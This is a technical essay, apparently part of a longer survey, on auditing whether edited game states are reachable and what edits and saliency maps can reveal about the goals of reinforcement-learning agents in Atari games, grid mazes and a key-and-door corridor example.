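| Setting a simulator's state variables | Unreachable state | Novel state, familiar state, or an edit that the game undoes |
| Setting a simulator's movement rules | Changed rules | Unreachable states as a consequence |
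| Changing the level generator | Unreachable from the training levels | Novel, if the tester permits the new generator's starts |
| Handing over after other moves | Novel state | Familiar state |

Most rows allow more than one result, so a tester has to check each edit individually. For an edit made at a single moment, it is enough to answer three questions in order. If the tester keeps editing during play, they first need to run the unmodified simulator one step from the edited state, with the same action and random numbers, and compare the outcome with what the agent actually gets next. Any difference in the state means that the rules have changed.

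### Audit step 1: could the simulator draw this image from some state?

If the tester edited the state, the level or the moves, some state produces the image the agent sees, and the tester doesn't need to search for one. For an edited or generated image, the tester must look for a state that produces it.

In a game as small as the corridor or Brown and Young's mazes, the tester can draw every state and compare it with the edited image. An Atari game is far too large for this. *ToyBox* (2018), an earlier paper on the Toybox simulator, gives the size of its memory as 1,024 bits, which allows about 10³⁰⁸ different contents. It takes less computation to read the positions of the objects off the edited image, enter them into the simulator, render the frame and compare the two images pixel by pixel. An exact match proves that the observation is possible, but a mismatch doesn't prove it impossible,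 since some other state might match.

To show that an image is impossible, a tester needs to know something about how the simulator draws frames. For example, if the simulator stores only one position for the player's submarine, no state can produce a frame with two submarines. Testers can find such facts in the code of an open simulator like Toybox, but they must infer them from experiments for the original Atari games.

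The comparison should use exactly what the agent receives. Many Atari agents receive a shrunken greyscale version of the screen, in which a change of colour may disappear. If an agent takes in four frames at a time, the tester has to find four successive states that produce all four frames.

### Audit step 2: does any route lead to that state?

The tester first lists the permitted starting states, then searches forward from them through all possible actions. This takes little compute in a grid world. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses grid-based test environments partly because a program can list every state and action and build a complete transition table.

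Brute-force search soon becomes impractical. Amidar has 88 line segments, each filled or unfilled, which gives 2⁸⁸ or about 3 × 10²⁶ combinations before counting the positions of the player and enemies. Toybox runs Amidar at about 250,000 frames per second on a laptop, so going through the combinations once would take some 40 trillion years. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, also conclude that brute-force search is impractical in large environments and suggest estimating distances between states instead.

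A short argument can sometimes replace the search. If a property holds in every permitted starting state and no action can destroy it, then every reachable state has that property, and an edited state without it is unreachable. In Witty and colleagues' grid, for example, the agent's row can never have changed by more than the number of columns it has crossed, which rules out the upper left corner. In Amidar, the player fills a segment by running along it, so the filled segments always connect to one another, and a state with a gap between two filled segments is unreachable.

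The property can also be a conserved quantity. In Breakout, the score plus the points left in the first wall is constant, so a tester who deletes bricks but leaves the score at zero creates an unreachable state. If the image the agent sees leaves out the score, the tester should also check whether some reachable state produces the same image.

Whether a state is unreachable can also depend on the starting state. Gajcin and Dusparic show two chess positions that differ only slightly, but no sequence of legal moves leads from the first to the second. The second position may still be reachable from the opening of a game.

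A route to the edited state shows that it is reachable, while a protected property that the edit violates shows that it is not. In a large game the tester may find neither, and the accurate entry is then "no route found", along with how far the search went. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) describes a trained network that estimates whether an agent can reach a proposed state, which helps filter out states that a planning program has made up. According to the paper, made-up states can still get through if the network is mistaken, so its estimate does not prove that a route exists.

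### Audit step 3: did the agent visit it in training?

A tester with a complete log of training can look up whether the agent encountered a given state. Storing all 1,024 bits of an Atari game's memory at each of 50 million steps, about the length of training in the Amidar experiments, takes 6.4 gigabytes. But the log often doesn't exist. Blüml and colleagues took most of their agents from public repositories. A tester who does the same would generally have to train a new agent and record its games, and that log would only show which states the new agent encountered.

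Exact matching can also be too strict. If the state includes a clock or a finely measured position, almost every state is new, even in the agent's routine games. The tester then has to decide which differences matter, or measure how close a state is to those in training.

Witty and colleagues recorded the activity of the network's last layer in training states and in edited states, and estimated the distribution of distances between the two. A large distance suggests that the network treats the edited state as unfamiliar, but a small one is harder to interpret, because a network that ignores the edited feature will respond to a new state just as it does to an old one. Witty and colleagues mention that a network could perform poorly because it conflates states that differ in important ways.

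A tester without training data could let the trained agent play and compare the edited state with the states the agent visits. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest this approach for judging whether a state is realistic. The sample leaves out states the agent saw only early in training, when it still played badly. A missing state may therefore be one the agent met thousands of times before it learned to avoid it.

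## What can an impossible observation reveal about a goal?

Much of the evidence from impossible observations comes from saliency maps. Most of the blurred or masked images used to make these maps could never appear in the game, but researchers often treat the maps as a guide to what the agent is doing and why. Saulières lists 32 works on saliency maps for reinforcement learning agents and five on counterfactual states. In 15 of the 32, the map comes from an attention mechanism inside the network.

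### From a highlighted patch to a claim about behaviour

Atrey and colleagues searched 90 papers for claims about agents that were based on saliency maps, and found 46 claims in 11 of the papers. In all 46, the researchers assumed that the agent was focusing on the highlighted region, and in 40 they also explained the agent's behaviour. One team wrote that an agent playing Enduro, a racing game, "celebrates in advance", because the highlighting moved from the cars to a counter once only 13 cars remained to be overtaken. Another team wrote that a Seaquest agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues could not see how any experiment would refute that claim.

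The three claims with further evidence show how such claims can be checked. One team suspected that a Ms Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they added a pellet right next to its usual route, and the agent left it uneaten. The same team inverted the formation of ships in Space Invaders. The agent kept shooting from the left, as it had in training, and failed to clear them. The third claim began with artificial Seaquest images, each designed to make one action look as good as possible to the agent. Many of them showed the submarine low on oxygen, whichever action the image was for, which suggested that the agent had not learned to surface for air. The researchers tested this hypothesis by watching the agent play ordinary games, and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

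Atrey and colleagues explain the weakness of the maps with a causal graph. In a normal game, the state determines the pixels, the pixels determine the network's score for each action, and those scores determine what the agent does. Blurring a patch adds a second cause of the pixels, so they object that such edits bypass the process that draws the pixels from the state. They add that the network's function may not be well defined for such images. The network does return a score for any image of the right size, but its scores for these images were never trained using rewards.

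They sort edits into three classes by what changes. A *distortion*, such as a blur, changes only the pixels. A *semantics-preserving* edit, such as mirroring a scene, changes the pixels and the state but leaves the concept of interest intact. A *fat-hand* edit also changes the concept, usually by accident, as when a tester teleports the player and alters several relevant things at once.

The classes are of little use for judging reachability, because the state behind a mirrored scene or a teleported player may or may not be reachable. They also depend on which concept the tester has in mind. For example, moving a tunnel in Breakout preserves the concept "there is a tunnel" but not "there is a tunnel on the right", and the agent may have learned the second concept.

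### Three claims tested by editing the game

Atrey and colleagues trained agents on Breakout and Amidar, edited the game state in Toybox, and made new saliency maps of the edited scenes. The simulator drew every edited scene, so each was a possible observation. Two of the three mapping methods blurred or masked parts of the scene, while the third calculated how the agent's output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. The experiments test whether the maps change as they should if a claim about the agent is true.

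The Breakout claim was that the agent aims at a tunnel, or gap, in the bricks. Besides mirroring the wall, Atrey and colleagues shifted it sideways. The highlighting around the tunnel weakened when the wall moved left and strengthened when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the pattern was still not a mirror image of the original. They concluded that the highlighting depends heavily on location. The map therefore no longer supports the claim, but the result doesn't rule out that the agent aims at tunnels, because nobody measured where it sent the ball.

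In Amidar, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player. The score has no effect on the enemies or the board. But Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that repeats a route could use the score to tell how far along it is. Atrey and colleagues manipulated the score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples:

- reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
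- replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixed it for the whole game at a number from 0 to 200
- started it at 3,000 and subtracted between 1 and 20 at every step.

All four manipulations changed how much reward the agent collected, typically because it died early, and the resets and random numbers damaged its play. The maps still highlighted the score in close to the usual pattern, so someone looking only at them could not have told which manipulations had damaged the agent's play.

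The statistics support the same conclusion. For maps that mask whole objects, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in highlighting ran from 0.04 to 0.27. Atrey and colleagues call all but one of these correlations insignificant in the paper's text, but their appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The correlations are still weak, since even the largest accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variance. Some of the correlation may also come from how they handled early deaths. When the agent died early, they froze its reward and set the highlighting to zero, which moves both quantities away from the original game together.

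The last claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies in order to avoid them. With object masking, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its highlighting in a recorded game ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies closer or farther away, the correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.04, and none was distinguishable from zero.

For maps made by blurring, the recorded game did fit the claim. The maps highlighted nearer enemies more strongly, with correlations between distance and highlighting from −0.19 to −0.32. After the edits, only one enemy still showed a clear effect, with a correlation of −0.13. The experiment moved only enemies that the maps already highlighted, which gave that enemy the largest sample. The samples for the other enemies may have been too small to reveal a small effect.

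Most of these state edits produce unreachable states, although Atrey and colleagues do not classify them that way. In the table, the permitted start is the normal start of the game.

| Edit | Resulting state |
|---|---|
| Mirroring the Breakout wall | Possibly reachable, since the ball might dig the mirror-image tunnel |
| Shifting the wall by part of a brick's width | Unreachable, because no move shifts a brick |
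| Resetting Amidar's score to 0 | Unreachable once the player has scored |
| Setting a random score | Unreachable unless the number happens to be right |
| Fixing the score | Unreachable except while the true score equals the fixed one |
| Starting at 3,000 and counting down | Unreachable, because a game starts at 0 and the score never falls |
| Moving one enemy in Amidar | Usually unreachable, because a timetable sets all the enemies' positions |

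The four score edits also change the rules, because the tester keeps overwriting the score during play. When the agent plays badly under a countdown from 3,000, it may be relying on the score, or the network may be failing on a combination of score and board that it has never encountered. An agent whose only goal was more points would have no obvious reason to die sooner, because the same moves still earn points.

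Researchers still lack a way to check a map directly against what a network computes. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) rebuilt the Atari console so that every step from joystick to screen is known and each part's influence on the rest can be calculated. In Space Invaders the joystick moves the player's cannon, yet the standard calculation gives the joystick exactly zero influence on the screen, because the cannon's position passes through a whole-number index. In a corrected calculation, all of the influence of a push to the right falls on the cannon. This shows that a mapping method can miss an obvious cause, although the example concerns the console itself, and Maier and colleagues have not yet applied the method to a trained agent.

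### What the network computes and what training taught it

Researchers outside reinforcement learning have argued at length about whether implausible inputs can explain a model. Much of the argument concerns *Shapley values*, which divide the credit for a model's output among its inputs. The method reveals the inputs one at a time, notes how much the expected output changes at each step, and averages these changes over every possible order. Inputs not yet revealed need stand-in values, which can be drawn either from data that match the inputs already revealed or from the data as a whole. The second option can create combinations that never occur.

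Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the second option with a small example. An algorithm receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal in the data and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. It outputs x₁ and ignores x₂. When both inputs are 1, the output is 1, which is ½ above average. If the stand-ins must match the revealed inputs, learning x₂ is as informative as learning x₁, so each gets a credit of ¼. If they need not match, x₁ gets ½ and x₂ gets 0, which is correct for this algorithm. But the second calculation requires running the algorithm on inputs such as (1, 0), which never occur in the data.

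To find out whether a mouse tracks the cheese or the corner, a tester also needs a case that the training data never contained. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) propose a compromise, which is to intervene on inputs but evaluate the model only where data are plausible. If "plausible" means "like the training data", this would rule out the case the tester needs.

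*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes the opposing case. Any expression that equals zero on all real data can be added to a model without changing its outputs on those data. In the example above, x₂ − x₁ is always zero, and adding it to x₁ gives x₂, so the data can't show whether an algorithm uses x₁ or x₂. Frye and colleagues demonstrated this with two networks that predicted people's incomes and agreed on 98.5 per cent of the data. They had trained the second to suppress its dependence on sex. Explanations built from implausible inputs gave sex no importance in the second network, while explanations based only on plausible inputs were similar for both networks.

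Frye and colleagues see this as a reason to distrust the first kind of explanation, because it can hide a bias that remains in practice. Someone testing goals, however, wants to find out how two models that agree on the training data differ.

Their objection to the outputs themselves is harder to answer. On inputs unlike its training data, a network need not follow x₁ or x₂, or anything else a person would recognise. Frye and colleagues trained a program to detect outliers among points with 20 features. In ordinary points all the features agreed, apart from some noise, and in outliers the first five disagreed with the rest. The program was always right, but explanations based on spliced-together points failed to rank those five features highest in a quarter of cases when noise was lowest and two-thirds when it was highest, because the splicing had created points that looked like outliers.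 *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a classifier that tends to label any image with many black pixels a dog. Its response to a dog photograph with parts blacked out would mostly reflect the added black pixels.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the right explanation method depends on the question. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision. In a simulation with real loan data, applicants reduced their predicted risk of default much more when they followed explanations that allowed implausible combinations. A biologist cares less about any particular model than about which genes affect a disease. In a second simulation, 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response to a drug, and explanations that respected correlations in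 the data identified more of those genes. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) draws the same distinction between information in the data and the effect of intervening.

By this standard, a goal test belongs with the loan example, because the tester is asking about one agent. But both of Chen and colleagues' examples use linear models. A linear model gives income the same weight for every applicant, including impossible ones. A neural network can respond to an input one way across all its training images and completely differently just outside them.

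Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, accept that the tester's change to the input caused the change in the model's output. They object that people take an explanation to describe what the model learned. Suppose a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and a tester then replaces the word with a "mask" symbol. The symbol never appeared in that training, so the answer depends largely on the model's design and its random starting weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly calls a model's behaviour on such inputs extrapolation.

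Hase and colleagues address this problem by including inputs with missing words in training. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by only 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on text with missing words improved by up to 22.9 points. Removing the most important words also affected the retrained models' confidence less than that of ordinary models, with a difference of as much as 24 points in one comparison. Some of a word's measured importance in ordinary models may therefore come from the strangeness of the edited input.

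Retraining an agent on edited screens has a serious drawback for a goal test, because the new training may change which goal the agent tracks. An easier check is to repeat the same edit on several agents that differ only in their random starting weights. If they react in unrelated ways, their reactions are weak evidence of what the reward taught them. If they react alike, chance in the starting weights is a less likely explanation, although a shared network design could also make them agree.

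### Edits inside the network

The same dispute has since arisen over experiments that edit a network's internal activity instead of its input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common editing methods push this activity outside its natural range. This can be harmless if the change has no effect on later layers, but it can also activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

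In the smallest example from Grant and colleagues, a three-unit network classifies inputs as A or B. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B input changes the answer to A. For one of the two B inputs, though, the change comes entirely from a unit that stays at zero for every natural input. The tester therefore gets the predicted answer without learning how the network normally recognises A. The researchers add that whether such a departure from natural activity does harm depends on what the tester wants to claim.

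Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether the distance between edited and natural activity could identify edits that worked for the wrong reason. They planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they knew which edits had worked through them. On a pronoun task, one standard distance measure scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where guessing scores 0.5, because the edits that worked through the hidden pathways tended to look more natural than the others.

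A better method forces later activity back into its normal range and checks whether the answer stays the same. It scored at least 0.82 when the pathway pushed individual units outside their usual range, but was unreliable when only the combination of units was unusual. In unmodified models, Liu and Chen found almost no reliance on out-of-range units in two families. In a third, about 30 per cent of successes in one demanding test depended on them.

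If game-playing networks behave similarly, an edited screen that looks almost normal is not necessarily safe. Edits found by searching for a particular result deserve extra suspicion. Liu and Chen planted pathways of the easily detectable kinds and let an algorithm search for edits that changed the pronoun. Between 81 and 100 per cent of the successful edits relied mainly on those pathways. Programs that generate game frames to make an agent switch actions also search this way. Olson and colleagues tried one such method that alters pixels directly, and it returned either the original frame or one covered in "snow".

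### From the cue to the object

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the inputs an algorithm receives from the things in the world that those inputs describe, and claim only that the inputs cause the output. By the same reasoning, a pixel edit in a game can show that the agent's choice depends on a cue in a particular picture, such as a patch of yellow, but it can't show by itself that the agent is pursuing the cheese that the patch depicts.

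A failure to react is even weaker evidence about an agent's goal than a reaction is. Suppose a network moves right if it detects either the cheese or a marker in the corner. If a tester covers only one of them, the network still detects the other and moves right. A tester who covered them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

An organised reaction to an impossible observation is more informative than a disorganised one. Suppose a tester paints a second piece of cheese into every frame of the maze, in a simulator that stores only one cheese position. If the mouse wanders about, the tester learns only that the paint affected the output. But if the mouse walks straight to the painted cheese from many different squares, the painted patch is steering it. Random behaviour is not a plausible explanation, because a mouse choosing randomly among four moves would make ten particular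 moves in a row only about once in a million attempts.

The goal behind that walk could still be cheese, anything yellow, or whatever is new in the picture. When the mouse arrives, the game does not end and the agent gets no reward, because the simulator has no cheese there. The same caution applies to a generated Seaquest frame in which an enemy appears on the left and the agent turns and fires. Olson and colleagues infer that the agent understands where enemies appear, but the frame supports only the narrower claim that an enemy-like shape on the left makes the agent more likely to turn and fire.

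Editing pixels does not always have this limitation. The simulator can draw all of the Breakout scenes that Atrey and colleagues used, and they point out that a tester could also have produced each one by repainting the image.

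## What can an unreachable state reveal about a goal?

If a tester only paints cheese into the image the agent sees, a mouse that walks to it gets nothing. When the tester edits the state instead, the simulator draws the new scene and also responds to what the agent does in it. The agent can pick up a key that the tester has put back on the floor, or leave by a door that the tester has opened. Its behaviour is then evidence about how it acts in a game situation, not only how it responds to a picture. But if play can't lead to that situation, training never rewarded any choice the agent made there.

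### Two goals that play can't separate

In the corridor, an agent whose only goal is the exit and one that also seeks keys for their own sake behave differently only in unreachable states, such as the one where the agent is in cell 3 with the door open and the key is still on the floor in cell 2.

Suppose reaching the exit is worth 1 to both agents and γ is 0.9. From cell 3, walking straight out takes two moves and is worth 0.9. Fetching the key first takes four moves, so the exit is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. The agent that wants only the exit goes right. If picking up a key is worth k to the other agent, going back is worth k + 0.73. That agent goes left only if k is more than about 0.17, so the test can't detect a weaker preference for keys.

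Starting the agent in the doorway, cell 4, helps narrow down k. The exit is one move away and the key is two moves back, so the agent should turn round only if k is more than about 0.38. If the agent maximises discounted reward, turning back from cell 3 but not from cell 4 would mean that it values a key at between 0.17 and 0.38.

The tests also need to rule out a much simpler agent, a network that always moves right whatever the picture shows. It would collect full reward in training, because right is the best move in every reachable state where the game is still going on. It would also look like an exit-seeker in the test with the open door. Closing the door distinguishes the two, because an agent without the key then has to go left.

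| State in cell 3 | Reachable from cell 1? | Wants only the exit | Also wants keys (k above 0.17) | Always moves right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key in hand, door closed | Yes | Right | Right | Right |
| Key in hand, door open | Yes | Right | Right | Right |
| Key on floor, door closed | No | Left | Left | Right |
| Key on floor, door open | No | Right | Left | Right |

The reachable states don't separate any of the three agents, and it takes both unreachable ones to separate them all.

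Even then, an agent that moves left with the door open may want the key itself, or it may want only the exit and have learned that it always needs a key to get there. It has only ever seen an open door while holding the key, so it has had no chance to learn that it can go through an open door without one. The medical AI of Bellot and colleagues presents the same difficulty, because its choice depended on which model of the world it had learned. Moving the agent to the doorway doesn't settle the matter. If it now walks out, it may like keys only mildly, or it may have believed that it needed the key to get through the door and now be past that obstacle.

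### Standing still in Amidar

The corridor agents are imaginary, and each follows its goal perfectly wherever the tester puts it. The Amidar experiments of Witty and colleagues show how far a trained network can fall short of this ideal. Their agents learned by deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward for each possible move and the agent takes the move with the highest estimate. The main agent trained for about 50 million moves, always from the same starting position. The researchers then tested it in games that each began with one of their five small edits.

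A low score after an edit might only mean that the edit made the game harder. To check, Witty and colleagues trained a separate benchmark agent on each kind of edited game.

| Edit | Benchmark agent's reward, as a percentage of baseline reward |
|---|---|
| One segment added | 94 |
| Player starts elsewhere | 90 |
| One to four segments filled in | 77 |
| One enemy shifted | 74 |
| One to four enemies removed | 14 |

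For four of the edits, the benchmark shows that an agent could still collect most of the usual reward. The figure for removed enemies is strange, since removing enemies should make the game easier. Those games were evidently hard for this training method, so a low score on them is poor evidence that an agent has failed to generalise.

The main agent did worst when the researchers filled in segments or moved the player's starting position. It mostly stood still and often lost the game without completing any segments. No obvious goal explains this. An agent with the goal of filling segments would have moved. One with the goal of avoiding enemies might have waited for a while, but it should have moved away when an enemy came close. The experiment provides good evidence of a loss of competence but very little about what the agent was pursuing in its ordinary games.

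The network's value estimates don't help much either. In normal games, their errors were small and roughly as often too high as too low. In edited games, and in games that the agent took over partway through, the network consistently overestimated how much reward the agent would collect. The larger the overestimate, the less reward the agent got. An agent could therefore stand still until it died while its network's value estimate remained high. Perhaps the network was responding to parts of the picture that the edit had left unchanged. A high value estimate in an edited state isn't a reliable sign that the agent is moving toward a goal.

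Distances inside the network are a more useful warning, because the agent played worst in the states where the last layer's activity was farthest from its activity in training states.

Witty and colleagues then changed the training but kept the reward and the rules the same. An agent that began each training game with 50 random moves collected almost twice as much reward as the main agent after all five edits. With a shifted enemy, its reward came close to that of the benchmark agent, which had trained only on such games. Stopping training early and halving the size of the network's later layers each helped slightly. The agents had the same reward function but differed in how they started their training games, how long they trained or how large their networks were. In a goal test, therefore, the reward alone can't explain why an agent stands still.

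The benefit of random openings was limited. The researchers also changed how the enemies moved, froze the early layers of each network and retrained the rest. The agents trained with random openings did not do consistently better in this test, so they may not have learned a better general representation of the game.

### Why practice in reachable states helps elsewhere

Those 50 random moves led only to reachable states, so it isn't obvious why practice in those states should improve play in unreachable ones.

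Weltevrede and colleagues offer an explanation based on their cross-shaped grid, where each of the four training levels has its own starting position and background colour. An agent that only follows the best routes sees each colour with a single best move, so it can learn "on this colour, go down" without using its position. If it visits every reachable state, it sees each colour with all the different best moves, and colour alone no longer predicts the best move. An agent that has had to ignore four colours is more likely to ignore a fifth. In their experiment, agents with ordinary training failed on a white background, but agents that began each game with an exploration phase of random length learned to cope with it.

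More variety can also do harm. In a later version of this work, Weltevrede and colleagues added random moves to the data of an agent learning the Four Rooms game. The agent performed slightly better on new levels, but its value estimates became less accurate across the training levels. When the network learns from a wrong estimate for one state, it may generalize the error to new states. In their own method, the agent explores first and then plays normally from wherever it ends up, which gave it broader experience and more accurate value estimates.

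Before running a goal test in an unreachable state, it helps to know how varied the agent's training was. If an agent from the narrow training wanders on a white background, it may simply have lost the colour it used to decide where to go. The same failure in an agent that had seen every colour with every move would be more surprising, and harder to blame on the background. Even so, broad training doesn't guarantee success. Weltevrede and colleagues note in the earlier version that an agent could act correctly in all reachable states and still be arbitrarily bad in unreachable ones.

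### What the reward leaves open

This lack of a guarantee follows from the quantity that training tries to maximise. Call a move together with the states before and after it a transition, x. The expected reward of a policy π is

J(π) = Σₜ γᵗ Σₓ Pπ(x at time t) · R(x)

where R(x) is the reward for the transition and Pπ(x at time t) is the probability that it happens at that time. If no play from a permitted start can lead to x, this probability is zero for every policy. The designers could change R(x) from 1 to minus a million without affecting the expected reward of any policy.

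Suppose the corridor's designers consider two reward functions. The first gives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, and the second gives a reward of 1 for reaching the exit with the key. An agent that starts in cell 1 can reach the exit only with the key, so both functions give the same reward in every possible game. If the designers trained one agent on each function, using the same random numbers, they would get two identical networks. In cell 3, with the door open and the key on the floor, moving right is best under the first function and moving left is best under the second. But the networks are identical, so they make the same move, and no test of these agents could reveal which reward function trained them.

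A tester therefore also can't conclude from the reward alone that a move in that state is a mistake. Whether an agent that leaves without the key has the wrong goal depends on what the designers intended, and nothing in the training records their intention.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove general results of this kind in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, for an observer who tries to work out a reward function from unlimited data. Even if the observer knows the exact total reward of every possible game from a permitted start, the reward for unreachable transitions can be anything. The observer also can't detect certain ways of moving reward earlier or later that cancel out over a whole game. Rewards for unreachable transitions are still unconstrained if the observer watches an expert who makes occasional mistakes and so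 sometimes tries every action.

A good agent's choice to avoid a state it could reach gives some information about the reward there. Suppose an observer sees an optimal agent pick up the key in cell 2 and walk straight to the exit, which is worth 0.81 at that point. If stepping back to cell 1 earned a bonus of b, the agent could take the bonus and then leave, for a total of about b + 0.66. Since it doesn't, b can't be more than about 0.15. Skalse and colleagues show that an optimal agent's behaviour indirectly limits the rewards in unvisited reachable states in this way. It does not limit the rewards in unreachable states.

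Skalse and colleagues also consider inferring a reward function in one environment and using it in another. If the reachable states are very different, there are no guarantees, and the result depends mainly on the learning algorithm's *inductive bias*, meaning the kinds of solution it favours when the data allow several. Even a small change to the rules can cause problems. In the original corridor, for example, the agent always picks up the key when it enters cell 2, so the data don't determine the reward for entering without picking it up. A slippery key would make that outcome possible. They prove that when rewards may depend on the outcome of a move, many kinds of data are compatible with any expected reward for the moves whose outcomes have changed.

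These theorems are about reward functions, but a tester is examining a network. If the agent stored its moves in a table with a separate entry for each state, the entry for cell 3 without the key would still hold its initial value, and a test there would reveal nothing about training. A network uses the same weights in every state, so training in reachable states does influence its behaviour in unreachable ones, but the network's design and the learning method determine how. A test can therefore accurately show what this agent does without showing how much of that behaviour comes from the reward.

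Sometimes the ambiguity is harmless. Skalse and colleagues say that an application tolerates an ambiguity if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in that application. If every future game starts in cell 1 under the old rules, nobody needs to know whether the agent would leave without the key. This matters in practice if somebody else might leave the door open.

### Edits that lead back to familiar states

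Researchers can learn more easily from an unreachable state when the agent can soon get from it to familiar states. When the agent is in cell 3 with no key and a closed door, one step left puts it back on its usual route, so only one of its decisions falls outside what the reward covered. If it then turns round and walks out, those later moves confirm that the edit hasn't disabled the network.

With the door open, going left for the key takes the agent to a state it could have reached in play. Going right takes it through the doorway without the key, and the game ends before it enters any reachable state. An agent that plans by estimating the value of the next state would be comparing a fairly reliable estimate with one that training never corrected. It might go left because its estimate for the doorway is wrong, and not because it values keys.

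A white background, by contrast, lasts for the whole game. Suppose an agent pursues the intended goal but has a 90 per cent chance of responding sensibly to each unfamiliar picture, independently of the others. It would make 20 sensible moves in a row only about 12 per cent of the time. The tester therefore learns little if the agent fails to reach the goal, since most agents with the right goal would fail too, but success is still informative because an agent is unlikely to make 20 suitable moves by accident.

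A tester has to watch whether an agent returns to familiar states, because it may not take a route back even when one exists. In Amidar, a player that starts in an unusual part of the board can walk to its usual route, although the enemies will be in different places by the time it arrives. Removing an enemy or adding a segment, by contrast, changes the game permanently. This suggests that moving the start should be one of the milder edits, yet it was one of the two that harmed the main agent most, because the agent stood still instead of walking back.

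### Should testers keep to states the agent can reach?

Researchers who use edited states to explain agents to people often require those states to be reachable. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) is the most explicit attempt to enforce this. It starts from a state where a user wants to know why the agent chose one action over another, and searches for a sequence of actions leading to a state where the agent would choose the other. A sequence scores better if it is short, if it reliably leads to the other choice when the game involves chance, and if the agent itself would be likely to take the actions in it. The paper calls this last property *fidelity*. If the agent would choose each of three actions with a probability of 0.8, for example, it would choose the whole sequence about half the time.

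They illustrate fidelity with an agent that needs either a red or a blue key to open a door. It may be true that the agent would have gone to the door if it had been holding the red key. But if the agent always prefers the blue key, this explanation is misleading about how it behaves.

These requirements are much stricter than reachability from a permitted start, because the new state has to be reachable from the state the user asked about, preferably soon and by the agent's own choices. A later variant, RACCER-Rewind, relaxes this a little by going back several steps and looking for a different path from there. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* compares the variants with GANterfactual-RL in a simulated bike-sharing system, where the agent moves bicycles between five stations. All the states from RACCER and its variants obeyed constraints such as a station's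 capacity, compared with 82 per cent of those from GANterfactual-RL.

Gajcin and Dusparic's user study provides the most relevant evidence for someone trying to identify a goal. In the study's small grid game, the agent had to shoot a dragon and might need to chop through a tree or a wall to get a clear line. After inattentive participants were excluded, 63 people had seen examples from RACCER and 58 had seen examples from GANterfactual-RL. The RACCER group predicted the agents' actions correctly 76 per cent of the time and the other group 71 per cent, a statistically significant difference.

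The participants also had to distinguish two agents with different preferences. One avoided costly actions and walked round walls, while the other chopped through them to finish quickly. When asked which agent they would use to save money and which to save time, the RACCER group chose correctly in 53 per cent of cases and the other group in 59 per cent. The difference was not significant, and guessing would give 50 per cent. In this study, reachable examples made people better at predicting moves but not at recognising what the agents preferred. The study used only one small game, and reachable states could have shown how the preferences differed, so the result doesn't prove that unreachable examples would have worked better.

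RACCER also can't find a state that doesn't occur in play. In the dragon game it returned nothing in 123 of 500 cases, and in 80 of these a well-trained agent would never have taken the action in question. Gajcin and Dusparic reasonably don't count those 80 as failures of the search. In the corridor, though, a well-trained agent never goes left in any reachable state. If a user asked when the agent would go left, RACCER would return nothing, even though the two unreachable states in the table above are the ones where going left would be informative.

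In their earlier survey, Gajcin and Dusparic want an explanation to give the user advice that can be acted on. They point out that the position of a goal may be part of the state but fixed by the rules, in which case telling the user to move it would be useless. That restriction is sensible for advice, but a tester moves the cheese for a different purpose, which is to find out whether the mouse follows it. A ban on changing fixed features would rule out the most common way of doing this.

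In their survey, Gajcin and Dusparic suggest collecting realistic states by letting the trained agent play, but they acknowledge that this won't work for every question. If an agent has two subgoals and is pursuing the first, a user might ask what it would do in the same state if it were pursuing the second. The agent's own games are unlikely to contain that case, and Gajcin and Dusparic don't say where else to look for it.

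There is still a good argument for preferring reachable states in goal tests, because the reward could have shaped the agent's behaviour in them and the agent may meet them in use. If a reachable state distinguishes two goals, a tester has little reason to start with an unreachable one. But the rules of a game can tie two features together so that no reachable state separates them. In play from cell 1 of the corridor, the agent is always holding a key when the door is open. In Amidar, one timetable moves all five enemies, so a tester who only lets the game run can never see how the agent reacts when a single enemy is out of place. Running more games or using a different player would not produce the missing states in either case.

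### Interventions that nobody could carry out

Philosophers of causation have faced a similar question. On the *interventionist* account, X causes Y if changing X by a suitable intervention would change Y. The intervention must be surgical, meaning that it affects Y only through X. James Woodward's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Causation and Manipulability*, discusses what the account implies when no suitable intervention is physically possible.

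Woodward's example is the claim that the moon's gravitational pull causes the tides. To test it by intervention, one would have to change the moon's pull and nothing else that affects the tides. But perhaps the only physical way to move the moon is to bring in another massive body, which would itself pull on the oceans. Woodward holds that the causal claim is still legitimate, because we can use Newton's theory to calculate what the tides would do if only the moon's pull were different. On this view, the change need not be physically possible, as long as a well-founded theory lets us reliably work out what would follow from it.

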